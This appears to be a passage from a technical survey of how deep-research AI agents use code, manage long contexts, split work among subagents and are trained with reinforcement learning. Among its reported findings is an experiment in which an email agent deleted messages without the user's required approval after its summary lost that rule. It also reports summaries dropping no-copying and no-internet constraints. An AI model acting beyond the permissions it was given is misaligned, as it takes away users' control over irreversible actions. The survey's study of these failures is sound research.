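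Much of the last gain came from one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, which scored 23.3% with separate calls and 48.4% with programs. For the other four models, the average rose only from 54.3% to 57.2%, and GPT-5.6 Luna did very slightly worse with programs. Programs also need enough steps to help. Limited to 10 steps, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 35.2% with programs and 39.1% with plain queries.

Liu and colleagues found that having an agent write search programs improved its speed more clearly than its accuracy. They compared Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using its built-in search with Codex using their library for writing search programs. The library cut the average time by about 30% on both tests. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 82.2% to 85.2%, but the difference could easily be chance, because the agent got 14 questions right only with the library and 9 only with built-in search. On WideSearch, which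 asks for large tables of facts, the score fell from 60.6% to 59.8%. The library also used a different search service, so code may not account for all of the difference.

An agent with a local collection of pages can work without a search engine. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus pages with command-line tools.

These experiments measure how much code helps an agent handle search results, but not how much accuracy the agent would lose without code on questions that require arithmetic or data analysis.

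### Faults between the tools

Even when each tool works correctly, the agent can pass the wrong data from one to the next, as it did with the metropolitan figure in the census example. Letting code call the search tool could make this mistake harder to catch. Suppose a program searches for both towns, takes the first figure it finds for each year and prints the growth rates. The model would see only "B: 0.260". The filtering that saves tokens would also have removed any sign that the 2020 figure came from a business directory. Printing the source and label of every figure along with the result could reduce this risk.

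OpenAI advises developers to have the model call tools from code when the steps are predictable, and call them directly when each result should influence the model's next decision. Much of research is the second kind of work. OpenAI's list of tools that code can call does not include its own web search.

Yu and colleagues observed agents pasting web addresses into the search tool. The search engine may treat such an address as a query and find nothing. Anthropic's search tool then returns an empty list instead of an error, so the agent could wrongly conclude that the page does not exist.

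Real errors can be just as easy to miss. Anthropic's search and fetch tools report them inside a response otherwise marked as successful. A program that only checks for results would therefore treat a refused search as one that found nothing. Li warns that when a test exceeds the limit on search requests, scores can drop without any visible failure. The refusals appear only in the output of the model's programs.

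## How does an agent work beyond the length of its context window?

An agent that reads 5,000 tokens of page text at each of 60 steps collects 300,000 tokens, not counting its own reasoning. Many open models released around the start of 2026 have windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the run would not fit. It would fit in the million-token windows of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, but at that rate those would fill up after about 200 steps.

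### Why a larger window is not enough

The first problem is the cost of rereading the history at every step. By the formula given earlier, an agent rereads 8.85 million tokens of page text in a run of 60 steps and 35.7 million in a run of 120. Many providers charge less for text that has not changed since the last call, but doubling the length of a run still roughly quadruples the amount of text the agent rereads.

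Models also use long inputs less effectively than short ones. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models as plain ReAct agents and found that accuracy fell sharply as trajectories grew. Qwen3.5-397B answered 35.0% of 100 BrowseComp questions correctly. In 53.4% of its runs, it gave up or submitted a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its reasoning. None of its runs reached the token or turn limit.

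Hard questions lead to long runs, so this drop in accuracy does not prove that length itself lowers accuracy. But the agents sometimes gave up even on questions they answered correctly in four attempts out of five. The researchers also had a model label the steps that made no progress. Among runs of similar length, agents generally gave up more often in those with more of these steps. Among runs with a similar share of these steps, they generally gave up more often in the longer ones. Telling Qwen3.5 to keep searching lowered its rate of giving up only from 53.4% to 53.0%. A long record of failed searches seems to make a model more likely to give up, even with plenty of room left.

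### Dropping old tool results

The simplest remedy is to keep the model's reasoning and actions but remove old observations, which usually take up most of the space. *MiroThinker* (MiroMind, 2025) describes a family of open research models that work this way. At each step, the model sees only the observations from the previous *K* steps, and MiroMind sets *K* to 5. In the 60-step example, the model would never have more than 25,000 tokens of page text in its context, and it would reread about 1.4 million tokens instead of 8.85 million.

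MiroMind found that this did not reduce accuracy, and it let the agent make up to 600 tool calls in a window of 256,000 tokens. The method delays the limit but doesn't remove it, because the agent's reasoning and actions still accumulate. Over 600 calls, they would fill the window if they averaged more than about 400 tokens per call.

The agent loses the pages themselves. Suppose in the census example it wrote "B: 23,310 in 2020" in its reasoning without noting the source. A few steps later, nothing in its context would show that the number came from a business directory. It could search again to check, but would have no particular reason to.

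A more drastic version, discard-all, clears every tool call and result once the history reaches a set length, and the agent starts again from the question. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes a medical search agent, says this can help because an overfull context often results from a poor search plan early in the run, and restarting removes that plan too. Discard-all raised its agent's accuracy by 10.58 points on BrowseComp and 9.58 points on the Chinese version. However, the agent also loses its record of which searches failed and may repeat them.

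An agent can also combine the two methods. The agent in *GLM-5* (2026) keeps recent results and restarts if its context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. The combination scored 75.9% on BrowseComp and did better than discard-all alone at every budget tested.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces earlier parts of the trajectory with a summary. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent starts as an ordinary ReAct agent. When the history approaches the context limit, the scaffold sends it to a second model, which summarizes the evidence so far, the gaps that remain and what to try next. The scaffold then deletes the history and continues from the question and the summary. It can do this any number of times. Some scaffolds, such as the one in *RECAP* (2026), also keep the last few steps word for word.

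*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the agent will need later. *KVMem* (2026) explains why no summarizer can always predict this correctly. Two different histories can have the same summary, and if the answer to a later question depends on the difference between them, the agent cannot work it out from the summary.

Summaries tend to lose exact numbers, exceptions and edge cases first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026). For example, a summary might record that a cancer drug is effective against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how strongly it acts on each.

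Caveats are easy to lose in the same way. After step 3 of the census example, the agent noted that it was unclear what area the directory's figure covered. If compaction happened at that point, the summary might read "B: 18,500 in 2010, 23,310 in 2020". Both numbers appeared in the search results, but this summary omits the doubt about the second, so the agent would probably treat that number as fact.

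*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured such losses on coding tasks. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and no deriving the new version from the original. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The model wrote each summary from the one before, so a lost rule did not come back. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

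In an experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent cleaning up an inbox needed the user's approval before deleting emails. It never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30% of sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out the approval requirement. Restating the requirement after compaction cut violations to 13%.

A scaffold can preserve the user's original instructions by copying them into each new context, as ReSum does with the question. Caveats the agent discovers during the run can still be lost, because they exist only in the history.

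### Notes in files

An agent can also save material outside the context window. For the census question, it could keep a file listing each figure with its source, year and area, and read the file before calculating. Files can hold whole pages, so nothing has to be lost. But the agent must recognize when it needs to check them. If its summary gives B's population as 23,310 without noting that the figure is in doubt, the agent may never open the file that explains why.

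There is little direct evidence on how much files help with web research. Salle and colleagues tested a related method on coding tasks, in which the scaffold saved the full history before each compaction and gave the agent its location. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine learning papers, this made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. These agents already had their work on disk as code, so saved material might help more when a research agent's findings exist only in its context. Short, organized notes might also be easier to use than a complete log.

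### Rebuilding the workspace each round

Compaction happens occasionally, but some agents rebuild their context after every action. In the design that Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, propose, the model at round *t* sees only

*s*ₜ = (*q*, *M*ₜ, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ is a report of the findings so far, *a*ₜ₋₁ is the last action and *o*ₜ is its result. The model then writes reasoning, an updated report *M*ₜ₊₁ and the next action *a*ₜ. The scaffold runs the action and builds the next workspace from the question, the new report and the new result. The workspace fits within 40,000 tokens no matter how long the run is.

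The model sees each result in full for only one round, so it loses anything it doesn't put in the report unless it searches again. It also rewrites the report every round, so it may have to carry a caveat through dozens of rewrites. A mistake in the report can also persist after the page that would correct it has left the context. Chen, Qiao and colleagues argue that regular rewriting filters out irrelevant material and early errors. Their evidence is the accuracy of final answers, which supports the method overall but doesn't measure how often the report loses something important.

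### Comparisons with the same model

Xia and colleagues compared seven methods with plain ReAct, running each question five times with a limit of 100 turns. The last two columns show averages across BrowseComp, BrowseComp-Plus and xbench-DeepSearch, another set of search questions. In the last row, the main agent hands tasks to subagents, which work in their own context windows and return only summaries.

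| Method | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp (% correct) | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp (tool calls) | Qwen3.5, BrowseComp (% unfinished) | Qwen3.5, three tests (%) | GLM-4.7, three tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 35.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summary at a set length | 46.6 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Summary after 10 turns | 46.6 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Summary when progress stalls | 45.8 | 53.4 | 37.0 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
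| Drop all results but the last at a set length | 44.6 | 40.8 | 17.0 | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Keep results from the last 3 turns | 43.8 | 40.5 | 4.2 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Keep the last 3 turns, plus summary | 48.2 | 46.8 | 17.6 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Subagents | 54.0 | 57.4 | 30.4 | 64.9 | 57.5 |

Every method beat plain ReAct on average. On BrowseComp, they also led Qwen3.5 to make about two to three times as many tool calls, so much of the gain probably came from searching for longer. Telling the agent to continue had almost no effect, so the shorter context seems to have made the longer search possible. More runs also went unfinished, and these counted as wrong. With a summary at a set length, Qwen3.5 failed to finish 38.0% of its BrowseComp runs but was right in about 75% of those it finished.

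The best method depended on the model. Subagents ranked first for Qwen3.5 and last among the seven methods for GLM-4.7. *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trained a separate manager for each agent's context and found that the managers kept more of the original text for stronger agents and compressed more for weaker ones.

How well compaction works also depends on which model writes the summaries. Wu and colleagues tested WebSailor-30B, an agent with a 32,000-token window, on BrowseComp. It scored 12.8% with ReAct and 10.3% when the scaffold kept only the most recent 22,000 tokens. With compaction, it scored 12.2% when an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, 16.0% when that model had been specially trained for the task, and 18.8% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

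On the coding tasks, Salle and colleagues found no method that consistently beat having the agent write its own summary. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries instead, GPT-5.4's PaperBench score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, but Claude Opus 4.6's score did not clearly change.

To test rebuilt workspaces, Chen, Qiao and colleagues compared IterResearch with a conventional agent trained on the same data. The conventional agent had a larger context window (64,000 tokens instead of 40,000) but averaged 36.5% across six tests, compared with 49.1% for IterResearch. The design also helped models with no special training. On BrowseComp, o3 scored 12.7 points higher when prompted to work this way than with ReAct, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 19.2 points.

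### Do more tool calls keep helping?

MiroMind presented making more tool calls as a third way to improve research agents, alongside larger models and longer context windows. Its main evidence is that reinforcement learning led the 30-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker to make many more tool calls, while its accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on average across four tests. But this training can also improve the model's choice of calls, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. MiroMind acknowledges that some of the extra calls were redundant or added little.

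MiroMind's next paper, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), argues that longer runs do not reliably help if the individual steps are poor, because errors build up. On five tests, MiroThinker-1.7-mini performed 16.7% better than an earlier model of the same size and used about 43% fewer rounds.

MiroMind also added a checking procedure that prompts the agent to explore alternatives and test them with its tools instead of going with its first choice. On 295 hard BrowseComp questions, this raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.5% and cut the average number of steps from 1,185 to 211. MiroMind selected questions that the agent often failed without the procedure, and this selection probably exaggerates both differences.

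Chen, Qiao and colleagues tested how the limit on turns affects IterResearch's accuracy, using 200 BrowseComp questions. As they raised the limit from 2 to 2,048, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 50.1%, though the paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5%. Accuracy rose most steeply between 16 and 128 turns, then leveled off. With the 2,048-turn limit, the agent used only about 80 turns on average.

Compacting more often also improves accuracy only slightly. When Xia and colleagues had Qwen3.5 summarize its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, it made 38% more tool calls on BrowseComp, but its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

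Compaction helps less when the window is large. Wu and colleagues tested Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp at several window sizes, with more tool calls allowed for larger windows. Compaction added 6.8 points with a window of 32,000 tokens, 1.2 points with 96,000 and 2.3 points with 128,000.

Context management can help less on harder searches. *LoHoSearch* (2026) introduces a test with more complex questions and a larger search space than BrowseComp. The best combination of methods for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was discard-all with a check that the answer met every condition in the question. It added 14.03 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch, where the agent still answered 16.82% of the questions correctly.

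## When does dividing the work among several agents help?

In the tests by Xia and colleagues, the benefit of subagents depended on the model. Larger comparisons also give mixed results. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a team of agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own research questions. Six months later, researchers from Google and MIT compared teams with single agents on six benchmarks and found that using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tasks and from how many tokens the teams and single agents could use.

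### How an orchestrator divides a task

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to subagents. Starting a subagent works like any other tool call. The orchestrator writes instructions and receives the subagent's answer as an observation.

theaiengineer, in *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, gives the example of finding every board member of every information technology company in the S&P 500, a list of about 65 companies. A single agent would work through them one by one. An orchestrator could proceed as follows:

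1. It splits the question, for example into five groups of 13 companies.
2. It writes a brief for each subagent, with the companies to cover, the date that matters and the form the answer should take.
3. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own ReAct loop.
4. Each subagent returns a summary, in this case a list of names and sources.
5. The orchestrator merges the lists, looks for gaps and contradictions, and starts more subagents if it finds any.
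6. It writes the answer.

Searching in parallel saves time, because the user waits only for the slowest group instead of all five in turn. Separate context windows also keep each agent's history short. Suppose five subagents share the 60-step run from the last section, with 12 steps each and 5,000 tokens of page text per step. Each subagent collects 60,000 tokens, whereas a single agent would collect 300,000. By the formula for rereading, the total number of reread tokens falls from 8.85 million to 1.65 million.

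Teams of agents usually use more tokens than a single agent, because they repeat each other's searches, exchange messages and explore more widely. Dividing the work could save tokens if the subagents did only the work that a single agent would have done.

The other drawback is that information is lost at each handover. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on the company's guidance, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent reads 60,000 tokens and returns 2,000, about 97% of the text never reaches the orchestrator. Most of that text is irrelevant, but the orchestrator has no way to check whether the summary left out an important caveat. The orchestrator can also attach a statement to the wrong source when it writes the report.

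How the orchestrator splits the task affects which information gets lost. If it gave each subagent one town in the census example, the subagent for town B would see both of B's counts and might notice that they covered different areas. If it instead gave one subagent the 2010 counts and another the 2020 counts, neither could make that comparison. The second could return "B: 23,310", and the orchestrator would calculate growth of 26.0%. Telling the subagents to exclude metropolitan areas would prevent this, but the orchestrator would have to anticipate the problem before any subagent had seen the page.

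### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the orchestrator design behind the company's Research feature, in which a lead agent plans the work and starts subagents, usually three to five. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that a separate agent handles the citations after the subagents finish. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, as Willison noted in *Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's post.

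Anthropic built a team of agents with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 for the subagents. *Parallel Subagents Unlock Research Scale*, a summary of Anthropic's post, reports that the team beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% and that parallel work cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. The 90.2% is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76%, and it comes from an internal evaluation that outside researchers cannot repeat. Anthropic also found that teams did especially well on questions with several independent directions to pursue, so the size of the gain depends on how many such questions the evaluation contained.

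The team also had more tokens to work with. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many. If the ratio was similar in the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95%. These are correlations, but they suggest that a team of agents may do better largely because it is a convenient way to use more tokens. The model mattered too, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

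### A comparison with matched budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of using several agents from that of a larger budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, keeping the tools and prompts the same. They gave single agents more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone.

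The researchers compared the single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directed the other agents and checked their work. In a decentralized team, the agents debated with each other. A hybrid team had an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

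| Benchmark | Task | Single agent (% success) | Independent team (relative change) | Centralized team (relative change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts in web pages | 31.8 | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9 | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2 | −14.9% | −3.1% |
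| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings, and the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft tasks, by contrast, the steps depend on each other. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. Their messages to each other used up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

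BrowseComp-Plus is the closest of the six benchmarks to deep search. The decentralized team did best on it, but raised the score only from 31.8% to 34.7%, a relative gain of 9.2%.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These numbers do not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. They are estimates, based on tokens in the trajectories, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The study also defines a measure based on results:

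*A* = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

Across all benchmarks, the single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent teams 63.0% and centralized teams 53.7%. Dividing each team's failure rate by the single agent's gives *A* = 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones. An orchestrator that checks the work seems to prevent some errors, but its effect on final answers is much smaller than the effect in the headline figures. The independent teams were also a weak comparison because their design included no way to catch mistakes.

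The researchers also found that teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is roughly proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate in standardized units. The expression reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. This threshold agreed with 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data are compatible with a wide range of thresholds.

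Larger teams had to spend more of their effort on coordination. For a team of *n* agents, the total number of turns was approximately

*T* = 2.72(*n* + 0.5)¹·⁷²⁴

By this formula, three agents need about 24 turns and six need about 69, nearly three times as many. Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning in teams of more than three or four. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team size for building web applications at about eight agents, measured by tokens per agent, though total token use kept rising with every agent added.

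Kim and colleagues also varied which member of a team had the stronger model. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralized teams with strong subagents did better than those with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. Anthropic, by contrast, had given the lead agent the stronger model.

The study has two weaknesses as evidence about deep research. First, its token budgets may not have been as equal as reported. Single agents and centralized teams succeeded about equally often, but single agents had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens. Second, the runs were short, averaging 7.2 turns for a single agent and 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. They would rarely have filled a context window, so the experiment could show little of the benefit of having several windows.

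### Single agents and teams on BrowseComp in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) each report BrowseComp scores for the same model alone and in a team, on much longer runs.

| Model | Setup | Correct (%) | Limit on total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One agent | 84.3 | 10 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Team of five | 85.4 | 5 million |
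| Claude Opus 4.8 | Orchestrator with subagents | 88.5 | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One agent | 90.4 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Four agents | 92.2 | Not stated |

Anthropic's orchestrator could only start subagents, wait for all of them to finish and start more; it could not search itself. It scored 4.2 points higher than the single agent, a difference of about 53 of the 1,266 questions, which is unlikely to be chance. But with no limit on tokens, the orchestrator could also use more of them than the single agent. OpenAI likewise says Ultra uses more tokens to get better results sooner. Neither company compared its team with running one agent several times and taking a vote among the answers, which is the simplest way to use extra tokens.

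The team of five had a lower limit than the single agent and scored 1.1 points higher, a difference of about 14 questions, which could easily be due to chance. All five agents saw the full question, worked at the same time and could send each other messages, and one was in charge of the final answer. The team's clearer advantage was speed, as Anthropic estimated that it took only 20% as long as the single agent. It was no faster on the easiest questions, probably because coordination took as much time as parallel work saved. On questions that earlier Claude models had mostly failed, it was typically about three times as fast. The team used more tokens than a single agent to reach the same score.

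These results do not fit a threshold of 45%, since both models did better in teams even though they already answered more than 80% of questions alone. One possible explanation is that a team can benefit from a larger budget even when it would do no better than a single agent on the same budget. Another is that separate context windows help more in long runs than in the short ones Kim and colleagues studied.

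### Dividing the work in advance

An orchestrator can base each new brief on what earlier subagents have found. *A Hierarchical Tree-based approach for creating Configurable and Static Deep Research Agent* (Prateek, 2025) describes a more rigid system, Static-DRA. The user chooses a depth, which is the number of times the system may split a topic, and a breadth, which is the maximum number of parts in each split. If a topic has fewer independent parts, the system creates only that many. Each part goes to a supervisor, which either has it split again or passes it to a worker that searches the web and writes about it.

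For a question about the investment philosophies of Warren Buffett, Charlie Munger and Duan Yongping, Prateek set the depth to 2 and the breadth to 5. The system made one branch for each investor and split each branch into three, which gave nine workers. One of them covered Buffett's idea of a "circle of competence". The limit on breadth shrinks by two at each level, so these settings allow at most 5 × 3 = 15 workers. Users can therefore cap the cost before the run begins, which is harder with an orchestrator that may start more subagents at any time.

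As a tradeoff, the system can't reorganize the work around what it finds. A language model decides whether a topic can be split and whether another worker has already covered it, but no agent revises the branches afterward, so a bad split goes uncorrected. In one run on the same question, the system created a branch on George Soros, whom the user had not mentioned, and another comparing Soros with Buffett. The system also merges results by appending each worker's text and citations to a list, so no step resolves contradictions between workers.

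Static-DRA scored 34.72 with Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, and Prateek found that greater depth and breadth raised the score. The experiment didn't include a version with flexible delegation, so it doesn't measure how much the fixed tree lowers quality.

### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) identified 14 types of failure. The published dataset has more than 1,600 annotated trajectories from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the shares below, which are based on an analysis of just over 200 trajectories. The examples come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

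| Category | Share of failures (%) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.8 | Ignoring instructions, repeating steps, losing track of earlier conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9 | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's findings |
| Verification | 21.3 | Stopping too soon, failing to check a result, approving a wrong one |

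Many of these failures also affect single agents, which can repeat steps or stop too soon. The frameworks studied include AutoGen, CrewAI and ChatDev, which are general or software-writing systems, so the shares of failures may differ for research agents. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not remove the failures. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the first version of their study also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and neither was enough to remove them.

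*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "delegation without integration", which is similar to ignoring another agent's findings and occurs whether or not the agents share a workspace. Other failures get worse when agents cannot see each other's context. One is "scope distortion", a sharper form of ignoring the task's instructions. In one design Anthropic tested, subagents received only the lead agent's instructions and not the user's question, so they could not tell if those instructions left out one of the user's conditions.

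*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two mistakes by teams of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In a team that worked in sequence, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In a team whose members criticized each other's answers, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. An orchestrator could make the first mistake if it receives only its subagents' conclusions, and the second if it settles contradictions by counting how many subagents support each side.

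### Which tasks are worth dividing

The board-member question suits a team of agents well. Each subagent can find one company's directors without knowing another's, and has to read many pages to produce a few lines. The orchestrator can then merge the lists with little interpretation.

The plasmon question from the first section is harder to divide, because the agent needed one search result to write a later query. But once it had identified four proceedings articles, four subagents could have read them at the same time. An orchestrator that delegates during the run can divide the work at that point, whereas the branches of a fixed tree are set before the articles are found.

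Some questions are harder to divide than they look. A comparison of five countries' unemployment rates can be split by country, but the answer is wrong if the subagents use different definitions of unemployment. Dividing such questions works only if the orchestrator can give every subagent the same definition, or if each subagent returns the definition it used along with the figure.

Dividing the work can also help with a hard search for a single fact, because subagents can pursue different guesses and only one has to be right. If a single agent would probably find the fact quickly, a team mostly adds cost.

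## How are models trained to carry out research?

A scaffold can divide up the work or shorten the context, but the model still chooses every query and interprets every page. General models can be poor at this with only a prompt to guide them. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven sets of factual questions. With a single retrieval, it answered 30.4% correctly. Two methods that prompted it to search repeatedly did worse, at 20.6% and 23.9%. After the researchers trained it inside the search loop, it answered 43.1% correctly.

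Developers usually train models to do research in three steps. They generate hard questions with known answers, train the model to imitate good trajectories, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Some add an earlier stage, called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text about planning, tool use and summarizing.

### Generating hard questions

Training requires thousands of questions that take a long search to answer but have answers a program can check. Writing such questions by hand is slow, so developers mostly generate them automatically. They choose an answer, follow a chain of related facts away from it, and describe the people and places in the chain instead of naming them. One example in *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is who designed the longtime home of the author of *The Catcher in the Rye*. The agent has to identify the author,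 then the house, then the architect. Describing the novel instead of naming it would add a fourth step.

Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) includes a question with a longer chain of clues. The question describes an army unit only through a commemorative coin, a war, a later change of name and its commander's report on a mineral discovery, then asks which regiment the unit changed places with in the 1930s.

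Hiding the names can leave a question with several right answers, or with a clue that gives the answer away. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, try to prevent both. They write several clues about a target *t*. If *C*ᵢ is the set of things that fit clue *i*, the clues must satisfy

|*C*ᵢ| ≥ *τ* for every *i*, and *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₘ = {*t*}

Each clue fits at least *τ* candidates, but only the target fits every clue. The researchers also add vaguer clues as distractors. One model then looks for another candidate that fits the whole question, and a second model tries to answer the question from scratch. If a solver with web access finds the answer in too few turns, a repair agent weakens the clues that were easy to search. These checks can still miss a second valid answer, and an agent that found it would get no reward.

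### Imitating good trajectories

In the imitation stage, developers run a capable model on the questions and keep the trajectories that score well. The new model learns to predict the reasoning and tool calls in those trajectories. Xie and colleagues used Tongyi DeepResearch as the teacher. When it failed a question with a checkable answer, they gave it the grader's feedback as a hint and let it try again.

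Imitation can produce most of the improvement from training. Pang and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, which scored 18.3% on BrowseComp. Imitation raised this to 55.5% on a sample of the questions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.6%. On GAIA's text questions, however, imitation added 2.9 points and reinforcement learning added 12.6.

### Learning from groups of attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times and a program scores the attempts. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, for example 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

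*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and *A*ᵢ is the attempt's advantage. If two of eight attempts are right, *μ* = 0.25 and *σ* = √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The update makes the text that the model wrote in the right attempts more likely and the text in the wrong attempts less likely. To keep any one update from changing the model too much, GRPO maximizes

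min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*)

where *ρ* is the new probability of a piece of text divided by its old probability, and "clip" keeps *ρ* within the stated range. Once text from a right attempt has become more than 1 + *ε* times as likely, raising its probability further brings no benefit.

If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Alibaba therefore removed questions that its model always or never answered correctly, and added harder ones as the model improved. It also left out the division by *σ*. Without that division, the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

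Developers exclude search results and web pages from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, because the model did not write them. Otherwise, training would push the model to reproduce the pages it read during a right attempt and to avoid their wording after a wrong one. When Jin and colleagues included the retrieved text in the loss, their model's average score was 34.3%, compared with 43.1% when they excluded it.

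### Results from three systems

Search-R1 was trained using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A month after Search-R1's release, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepResearcher, a model of the same size, on the live web. Tongyi DeepResearch, which has 30.5 billion parameters, was trained using both fixed and live sources.

| System | Test | Comparison | Score after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
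| Search-R1, 7B | Average of seven question sets | Same model with one retrieval: 30.4% | 43.1 |
| DeepResearcher, 7B | Bamboogle | Prompted agent with web search: 53.6% | 72.8 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | GAIA | OpenAI's deep research: 67.4% | 70.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp | OpenAI's deep research: 51.5% | 43.4 |

Search-R1 gives the clearest evidence that training a model with search in the loop helps, because its baselines used the same data, retriever and family of models. Reinforcement learning without a search tool reached 27.6%, so practice at reasoning does not explain the gain. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gain over a single retrieval was smaller, from 27.0% to 32.5%. Most of these results came from PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. Models trained with GRPO learned faster, but their rewards collapsed after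 many steps.

DeepResearcher's largest gain over a prompted agent was 28.9 points, on a question set also used to train it. Bamboogle is a better test of general skill because none of its questions came from the training sets. Alibaba compared its agent with another company's product, so the effect of reinforcement learning can't be separated from the effects of the model, the questions or the earlier training stages.

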